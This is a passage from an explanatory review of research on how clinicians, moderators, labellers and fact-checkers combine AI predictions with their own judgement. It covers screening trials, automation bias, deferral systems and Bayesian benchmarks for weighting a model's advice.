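The best evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from breast screening, where radiologists in several countries now use it on real patients. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the system assessed every mammogram first and sent about 90% to a single radiologist working with its output, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

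Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a clear increase, and the AI group needed 44% less reading work.

Finding more cancers at screening would be less useful if more cancers were also found between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis of these "interval cancers" in January 2026. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, but it was too small to show that it was better. Sánchez adds that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with a specificity of 98.5% in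 both. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

Detection has also risen in routine use, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark. In Germany, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised.

### How both findings can be true

A tool can mislead radiologists badly whenever it is wrong and still help overall, if it is wrong rarely enough. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of their 40 test mammograms, a much higher error rate than one tool built for screening has shown. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3% on about 116,000 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. These figures and the system's detection rate imply that, of every 1,000 women, about 17 had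 cancer. The system missed about 8 of them and wrongly flagged about 56 healthy women, so it was wrong on roughly 6% of all women.

This example assumes that wrong suggestions lower very experienced readers' accuracy by 37 points, the largest loss that Dratsch and colleagues' figures allow. By the break-even formula, correct suggestions must then raise accuracy by about 16 points to make up for the loss if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by only 2.4 points if 6% are wrong. The same readers could therefore lose accuracy from the suggestions in one setting and gain it in the other. This is only an illustration, because the two studies asked radiologists for different judgements.

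The overall error rate was 6%, but the system missed cancer in 46% of the women who had it. The first human reader missed 56%, and some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time, because the follow-up period was 39 months. The system could badly mislead a radiologist about only these women without much effect on the average.

A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests this can happen. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them, which means they made more errors of omission. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the 39% is not an estimate of sensitivity in ordinary screening.

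MASAI could not have detected such losses directly, because each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two procedures. Radiologists may have missed some of the interval cancers in the AI group because the AI had missed them. The trial does show that any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere. The AI's score also helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, so some of the improvement may have come from that decision and not from what the radiologists saw on the screen.

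Tools in clinical use are wrong much less often than the suggestions in the planted-error experiments, as Sánchez and other critics of those experiments point out. But a system that shows its predictions on the cases it defers can be wrong on those cases even more often than the planted mammogram suggestions were, as the wildlife model was. A radiologist who sees predictions only on deferred films is in this respect closer to Dratsch and colleagues' readers than to those in MASAI.

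The planted-error experiments don't match deferral exactly. Planted errors can fall on easy films, where a radiologist has a good chance of noticing them, whereas deferred films tend to be hard. But a radiologist who knows that the model has deferred has a reason to distrust its prediction, and the readers in the planted-error experiments didn't have that reason.

### Unaided decisions after working with AI

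All of this assumes that the unaided decision stays the same while the display changes. A study of colonoscopy gives some reason to doubt that. In randomised trials, software that marks possible adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during the examination has helped doctors find more adenomas. In one trial of 685 patients, described by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

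Budzyń and colleagues then studied colonoscopies performed without the software. Their data, also in Sánchez's review, came from 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software into routine practice. The detection rate in these colonoscopies was 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The fall is only an early warning, because the study did not randomise patients and the mix of cases may have changed between the two periods.

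If the fall is real, hiding the prediction on deferred cases would not make the old labels accurate again. An endoscopist who uses the software on most patients might do worse on the deferred ones than she did before she started using it, even if she sees no prediction for them. To find out, a designer would have to keep collecting unaided decisions after deployment.

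## Experiments in content moderation, data labelling and case screening

Moderators and data labellers handle far more cases than clinicians do. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection of almost two million comments from about 50 news sites, roughly 2.5% of them toxic. People who label text often spend less than a minute on each item, and they frequently disagree about the right answer. There is no test comparable to a biopsy for whether a comment is toxic, so the "true" label is usually whatever most of a small group chose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 15 people labelled the same excerpts from community conversations by theme, and their agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme. Labels also have effects beyond the original decision,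 because developers use them to train and test later models.

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers from Prolific or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. There is little evidence on professional moderators.

### Moderation studies without working moderators

Kivlichan and colleagues, from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, studied how a model should choose comments for human review. They recruited no moderators. Their simulated moderator labels every comment correctly, which is a stronger assumption than that of a fixed expert. The accuracy of the whole system is then

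$$\text{model accuracy}+\alpha\times \mathrm{RE}$$

where α is the share of comments that go to the moderator and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of those comments that the model would have got wrong.

A real moderator also makes mistakes. If she is wrong on a share m of the comments she reviews, each reviewed comment adds RE − m instead of RE, and review lowers accuracy if m is larger than RE. For example, if the model is wrong on 30% of the reviewed comments and she is wrong on 10% (both numbers are invented), review adds 20 percentage points of accuracy on those comments. If seeing the model's score raises her error rate to 15%, the gain falls by a quarter, to 15 points.

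Platforms commonly send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. Kivlichan and colleagues got better overall results with a simulated moderator by sending the comments on which the model was least certain. The simulated moderator could not react to how the comments were selected, but a human might. If a queue holds only the comments that the model scored as most toxic, a human moderator can infer the prediction even with no score on the screen. If it holds only uncertain comments, she can infer only that the model was unsure, much as she would from a deferral notice.

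In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues had people decide in advance when to trust a model. They asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers to write keyword rules. In most conditions, the system would report a comment only if it contained a keyword and the model predicted it was toxic. A comparison group wrote rules that reported every comment containing a keyword, as Reddit's AutoModerator tool can. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, on which the model did much worse.

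On both sites, the rules made the model's reports more precise, so a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. Combining rules with the model also beat keywords alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where some of the model's output misled people. Participants who saw no model output wrote more precise sets of rules than those who saw the 15 words that the model relied on most. More than half of the Reddit participants who saw any model output chose the same common swear word as a rule, although Reddit users often write it without hostility. The word was not among the ten most popular rules in the group that saw no model output. A bad rule affects every comment that contains the word, so over-reliance at this stage can do more damage than accepting one wrong label.

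Lai and colleagues also informally ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. These moderators clearly weren't accepting whatever the model reported. But moderators can easily notice false reports, whereas they may never see a toxic comment that the model misses.

### Fact-checking the sentences a model is unsure about

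The experiment closest to a real deferral system comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked Prolific workers, who had not been selected for skill at fact-checking, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI system did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

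The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the workers. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to individual raters, with about 72 people in each group. These are the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the most informative comparisons:

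| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than unaided |

Only the search results and quotations raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The table's two unaided figures imply an average of about 67.4%, not the reported 69.3%, so the gain could be from about 4 to 6 points. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but they lost those gains on the sentences it got wrong.

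A rater who sees only quotations still has to reach a verdict. The quotations may also be sound, and therefore helpful, even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Telling raters how confident the AI was did not prevent over-reliance. A verdict marked "low confidence" still gives raters an answer to accept, unlike the near-50% probabilities in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

The AI helped less as the raters improved with practice. In a later wave of the experiment, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output reduced it. Displayed predictions also reduced accuracy on a dataset of fraudulent emails.

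Practice may account for some of the improvement in the study's best result. The whole system reached 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations, but the researchers compared this with unaided ratings from the first wave. In the last wave, the system reached 90.3% with unaided raters.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence items, and the model had answered only 46 of them correctly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46. On the other 76, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Many would presumably have been wrong without it, so counting how often people repeat a model's errors can exaggerate the harm.

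### Who accepts a wrong suggestion, and when

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The original paper reports both findings, but the one about effort is less worrying than it sounds.

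Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked Prolific workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each worker checked ten tables, but the results counted only the last seven, which had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.

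The extra effort of typing in a figure made workers more inclined to agree with the AI. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but the two groups were about equally accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for workers' characteristics.

Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey, so the task could not have influenced the answers. But only 1,230 of the workers had taken that survey. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else that goes with liking AI may explain part of the difference.

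Workers caught about 82% of misspelt or invented figures and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. On one table where the suggestion was right for a technical reason, just 21% of workers accepted it. Many evidently didn't understand the rules well enough to judge these cases. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made anyway.

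Two other changes had no clear effect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but both groups handled the remaining seven in much the same way. That somewhat weakens the suspicion that accurate opening examples inflated people's trust in the camera-trap and mammography experiments, although those runs were longer. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either.

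A common objection to experiments with crowd workers is that they may have no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests this could explain why automation bias was common in studies that used Mechanical Turk workers, and weak or absent in several that gave domain experts realistic tasks. If so, the bonus should have reduced the bias, though a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 may have been too little to test the idea properly. Clinicians also followed planted errors, which suggests the problem is not limited to unmotivated crowd workers.

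### Suggestions for subjective labels

Schroeder and colleagues studied labelling that depends on interpretation. In the main part of their experiment, crowd workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose among 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The 410 participants included those in repeat tests with another model and a second set of conversations.

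Majorities working without suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Majorities who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. Assuming that they kept the themes they would have chosen anyway, they accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have left out. People in the camera-trap experiment adopted the model's answer in only about one disagreement in six. The gap may partly reflect that the camera-trap figure is for individuals rather than majorities, but people probably also have less reason to resist a plausible suggestion when a question has no clear right answer.

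Majority voting did not protect the labels from automation bias. It works well when people make different mistakes, as in Jain and colleagues' first wave, where it raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a suggestion shown to all five labellers can push them in the same direction.

The suggestions did not save time, although the workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful they were. These workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. They may have been partly right, because a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a hurried reader missed. People agreed too little for the unaided majority to be treated as simply correct. But the labelling procedure can change a study's conclusions. Unaided majorities identified 4 excerpts with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data, while majorities who saw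 GPT-4's suggestions as text identified 19.

### How anchored labels return to the model

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels and adds few extra ones. The same GPT-4 output averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the people labelling had seen its suggestions.

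A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a deferral system. A model labels 1,000 comments and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of these, accept the other 60 and make no mistakes of their own. A developer who treats the reviewed labels as true will find only 40 errors and conclude that the model is 96% accurate, when it is 90% accurate.

The system risk measures both the model's loss and the expert's against the true answer y. If the reviewed labels are used as y, the model's 60 accepted errors count as correct, and an expert who judges those comments correctly is marked wrong. The designer then overestimates the model's accuracy and underestimates the expert's on these comments, so the system will defer too few similar comments to the expert. Using aided decisions as a record of h₀(x) is a separate problem, though a log of aided decisions can cause both.

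A new model trained on the reviewed labels would learn the 60 errors as correct answers and might then suggest them to the next group of reviewers. Beck and colleagues warn of this cycle, and cite earlier research which found that people reviewing a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people labelling from scratch. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a rule.

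Schroeder and colleagues showed that labels anchored to model suggestions inflate a model's score, but they did not train a new model on those labels and repeat the experiment, so how quickly errors would build up over repeated rounds remains unknown. Developers can detect the inflated scores by having people label a test set without suggestions.

### The child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions by call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, which workers could skip only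 with a supervisor's approval.

A technical fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros when the records contained other values. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that the correct calculation would have marked as mandatory, up from 58%, while the overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

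Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The agency offered the family services after more than half of the investigations in this range where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made less difference to workers' decisions, except in the top range.

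De-Arteaga and colleagues give several possible reasons for the workers' success. Workers heard the allegations and could look up the records behind the score. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. The tool gave only a number, and the researchers suggest that a summary of the data might have discouraged workers from checking the original records. Workers also had the authority to disagree with the score. Because the study relied on past decisions, the researchers could not separate these explanations.

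The type of error probably mattered too. When a query wrongly returned zero, the correct information was still in a record the worker could open. A deferred case can be difficult even when all the data are correct, and then there may be nothing to show the expert that the model is wrong. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. A worker who decided mainly from the call and the records would often depart from a wrong score without realising it was wrong.

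The hotline results may not last as staff are replaced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction will do as well, because they will not have spent years making the same decisions without a score.

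## How experts weigh the model's probability against their own judgement

The call workers in Allegheny County had to combine a risk score with what they heard on the phone. Researchers can tell whether people in that position give a score too much or too little weight only if they know how much it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides that benchmark.

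### The Bayesian benchmark

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of pneumonia are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. Suppose that the radiologist and the model have independent evidence. This means that among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it, knowing one of the two estimates doesn't help to predict the other. Then

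$$\text{combined odds}=\frac{\text{expert's odds}\times\text{model's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of such patients who have pneumonia. The radiologist and the model have each already accounted for the base rate, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing by the prior odds removes the extra count.

If the radiologist's probability is 0.30, the model's is 0.80 and the base rate is 0.50, the combined odds are 0.43 × 4 ÷ 1, or about 1.71, which is a probability of about 0.63.

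The base rate can greatly change the answer. If only 10% of such patients have pneumonia, the same two estimates combine to about 0.94. The radiologist's 0.30 is now three times the base rate, so she too has found evidence of pneumonia.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to give the model's evidence a weight w:

$$\log(\text{combined odds})=\log(\text{expert's odds})+w\,\big[\log(\text{model's odds})-\log(\text{prior odds})\big]$$

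When the model's evidence is independent of the expert's, the right weight for the model's probability is 1. In the first example, a radiologist who gives the model half that weight arrives at a probability of about 0.46 instead of 0.63. If she diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability is above one half, she will reach the opposite diagnosis.

### When both have read the same film

A radiologist and an image model usually look at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. Suppose each gives a probability of 0.80 and the base rate is 0.50. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 0.94. If both are reacting to the same shadow in the same way, it stays at 0.80. Between these extremes, it depends on how strongly their evidence is correlated. If the two are equally reliable and their evidence is normally distributed with correlation ρ, the combined log-odds are the sum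 of their log-odds divided by 1 + ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a combined probability of about 0.86.

Overlap can even reverse the direction in which the radiologist should adjust her estimate. Suppose she sees a conspicuous shadow of a kind for which the model usually gives 90%, but this time it gives 60%. With a base rate of 50%, a prediction of 60% is weak evidence for pneumonia if she knows nothing else. But she has seen the shadow and would have expected a higher number, so the 60% is a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise it.

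A very accurate model can be of little use to an expert who already has most of the information it provides. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), whether advice helps depends on two main forces, one of which is how much information the model adds to what the person already knows.

### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with the Bayesian benchmark. The figures here are from the August 2026 version. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The chest X-rays and records came from 324 patients in Stanford's healthcare system.

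The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

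A radiologist who reads the same film with and without the AI may remember it, which makes her two decisions hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to deal with this. In the largest, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, the other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

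Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

The AI, an academic system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since seeing them narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. Yet their average error did not fall significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

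The AI's predictions made little difference on average because they improved radiologists' judgements in some cases and worsened them in others. They helped when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent.

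A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI would not show this pattern. She might do worse on a particular film after seeing the prediction, but over all the films on which the AI gave a probability of, say, 40% to 60%, seeing it would either improve her average accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues estimated two weights in this equation:

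$$\log(\text{aided odds})=b\times(\text{evidence from the AI})+d\times\log(\text{unaided odds})$$

A Bayesian has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own. The researchers estimated this added evidence by training a machine-learning method on the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then tested whether the aided answers better fitted a model in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, or one in which radiologists ignore it.

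The version in which the radiologists ignored the overlap fitted best by a wide margin. In that version, the weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. The radiologists therefore underweighted the AI's predictions, a form of under-reliance that the researchers call automation neglect. They also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of what they had already seen in the film.

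Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough may miss some of the benefit, but any decision she changes because of the prediction will be the one a Bayesian would make. Ignoring the overlap can make her adjust too far, or in the wrong direction.

The earlier example shows how the same reader can follow the AI too little on one film and too much on another. Her own probability is 0.30, the AI's is 0.80 and the base rate is 0.50. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's judgement and 0.88 on her own, she reports about 0.40. If the AI has found something independent of her evidence, the right answer is 0.63, and she has moved too little. But if her 0.30 already reflects everything the AI has picked up, she should have stayed at 0.30. Both probabilities are the same in either case, so she needs to know how much the AI's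 evidence overlaps with hers.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the unaided estimates by what ignoring the overlap would do to a reader who otherwise gave the AI full weight. They measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the correct answer, 0 or 1, so a negative change is an improvement:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of estimates | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
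|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than warranted | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, larger than warranted | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes almost exactly cancel when each group is weighted by its share, so the predictions seemed to make no difference on average. The estimated equation gets the direction of all three changes right but understates their size, predicting an improvement of only 0.018 in the first group. The two weights roughly describe how radiologists combine evidence. Individual radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

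AI predictions between 20% and 60% were harmful partly because radiologists tended to report higher probabilities with them than without them, whereas a Bayesian would have reported lower ones. This is probably because a prediction of 40% is still evidence for an uncommon condition, and a radiologist who has already taken an ambiguous shadow into account counts it again when she sees the prediction.

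### Why more trust may not help

Training radiologists to trust the AI more may not make them more accurate, even though they underweight it, because a low weight also limits the damage from counting the same evidence twice. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, shows mathematically that distrust can compensate for ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the worker's own, so the level of trust that maximizes accuracy depends on the AI and the task. A worker who ignores this overlap can even become less accurate when she gets a more capable AI.

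Bennouna applied this theory to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot. Its help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would. Correcting their trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

It is also unclear whether people distrust the AI or overrate their own judgement, since either could keep their answers too close to their first view. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight and their own evidence too much. Statements that participants reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, participants gave the AI's prediction too little weight.

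Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Apart from the feedback they received, the fact-checkers had evidence that overlapped with the AI's much less than the radiologists' did, with a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Lay people with a search engine may also judge their own ability differently from radiologists with years of training. Whatever the reason, an overconfident fact-checker needs feedback on her own record, because better information about the AI wouldn't correct her overconfidence.

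Confidence seems to matter in other settings too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people updating their beliefs after an AI recommendation give it less weight when they are more confident in their first view. That is reasonable if confidence tracks accuracy, but harmful if it doesn't.

Bayes' rule also treats the expert's own evidence as fixed, but the AI's prediction can change how much evidence she collects. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a 50% probability. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduction in effort had only a modest effect on accuracy. It would be more serious in a job where the expert's search is the main safeguard against the model's mistakes.

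### Which cases to give to whom

Agarwal and colleagues used the radiology results to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice depended on the AI's probability, the cost of a radiologist's time ($10), and the cost of missing a condition.

If radiologists were Bayesian, there would be no reason to hide the prediction from them. The AI would decide the cases in which a radiologist was not worth her fee, and radiologists would see its prediction on all the others. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the AI decided almost everything when a missed condition cost less than about $100. When it cost far more, radiologists took part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. On films where the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the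 AI alone still outperformed them.

These figures are for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), and the researchers did not test the resulting policy on new readers. Radiologists who received only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently, as the galaxy experiment in an earlier section suggests. The fact-checking study did test its policies on new participants, and there too most of the gain came from dividing the cases well.

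### The weight of advice

Many experiments use a simpler measure than the weights in a Bayesian equation. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is

$$\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice and 1 means that she adopted it, as with the reliance score in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment. If she starts at 30%, sees a model prediction of 80% and ends at 45%, the weight is 0.3.

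The measure is less suitable for probabilities than for quantities such as the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, where the best answer often lies between two estimates. With independent evidence and a base rate of 0.50, a Bayesian who starts at 0.30 and sees the model's 0.80 should end at 0.63, a weight of about 0.66. If she starts at 0.60 instead, she should end at 0.86, a weight of about 1.3. When two independent sources both favour pneumonia, she should be more confident than either source alone would make her, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two estimates. The pathologists' regression weight of 0.44 is therefore not comparable with the radiologists' 0.26, which applies to log-odds.

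How much weight a person should give a model's prediction depends on what relevant information they have that the model lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), online participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information about the product. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

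An invented example shows why. An algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, a manager knows about a promotion that the algorithm doesn't account for, and she correctly expects 140. For the second, she has no special knowledge and guesses 80. If she averages her figures with the algorithm's, she forecasts 120 and 90. She has followed the algorithm too closely on the first product, where she knew more, and not closely enough on the second. The radiologists' errors followed the same pattern, although they came from overlapping evidence.

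Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one experiment, they showed people which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, and prediction error fell by 25%. In another, they encouraged people to start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only because of information the algorithm didn't have, and error fell by 34%.

The first remedy may not be enough for radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists in their study that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. The second remedy is harder to apply to images than to sales. A radiologist can adjust the AI's probability to account for a cough mentioned in the notes, because she knows the AI didn't use them. But she can't tell from a list of the AI's inputs whether it misread something she noticed in the X-ray.

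Giving the model's prediction the same weight in every case is a particular problem in a deferral system, because an expert who settles on that weight on ordinary cases will tend to give the model too much weight on deferred ones.

### When following advice is a bias

In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects that researchers often call people biased for responding sensibly to the information they were given. His main example is a pair of experiments from 2022 by Rastogi and colleagues, in which crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but in the second experiment it was only around 60% accurate on the main task. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers, which Rastogi and colleagues took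 as evidence that anchoring bias reduces accuracy.

Collins points out that the workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI completely. They would then have given up the improvement they got when it was right, which was also large.

The benchmark supports him on these workers. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker is right 65% of the time on her own and that her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 85% accurate, it is right in about 75% of the disagreements where one of them is right, so she should normally adopt its answer. If it is 60% accurate, it is right in only about 45% of them, and she should keep her own. Workers who believed what the researchers told them were therefore reasoning well from a false premise. The same may be true of clinicians in the planted-error studies, particularly those who first saw a run of correct suggestions.

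The workers still relied on the AI more than its true reliability justified. The remedy is to tell them how accurate the AI is on these cases, and it would be a mistake to teach them to be more sceptical in general.

Collins's objection has less force against the radiology results. Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists how well the AI actually performed and showed them 50 examples of its output. They also compared decisions made with and without the AI, and found that its help did harm across whole ranges of predictions, where it would have done a well-informed Bayesian none. The radiologists may still have been reasoning correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked, a possibility the researchers explicitly leave open. Their answers still departed from the Bayesian benchmark, which counting how often they repeated the AI's mistakes would not have shown.

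Collins also argues that people more often follow AI too little than too much. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result fits his view but doesn't establish it, because people who followed the AI on the wrong cases would also do worse than the better of the two. The low average weights in the radiology and ChatBench data support his view more strongly. But they are averages over all cases, and an expert can underweight a model on most cases while overweighting it on the few it defers to her.

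## Models of when an expert switches to the model's answer

Many systems show the expert a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no animal present", instead of a probability. She can then keep the answer she would have given or switch to the model's. Several research groups have tried to predict which she will do. Their theories are models of people, but "the model" on its own still means the machine.

### A constant switch rate

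Suppose an expert doing a yes-or-no task switches to the model's answer in a fixed share s of the cases where they disagree, called the switch rate. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

Let u again be her unaided accuracy on the cases that the model gets right, and w her unaided accuracy on those it gets wrong. Switching can correct only her wrong answers and spoil only her right ones, so the gain and the loss are

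$$g=s\,(1-u),\qquad l=s\,w$$

Suppose s is 0.4, u is 85% and w is 70%. A right prediction raises the expert's accuracy by 6 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by 28. By the break-even formula, showing the model's answer helps only if the model is right in more than about 82% of cases.

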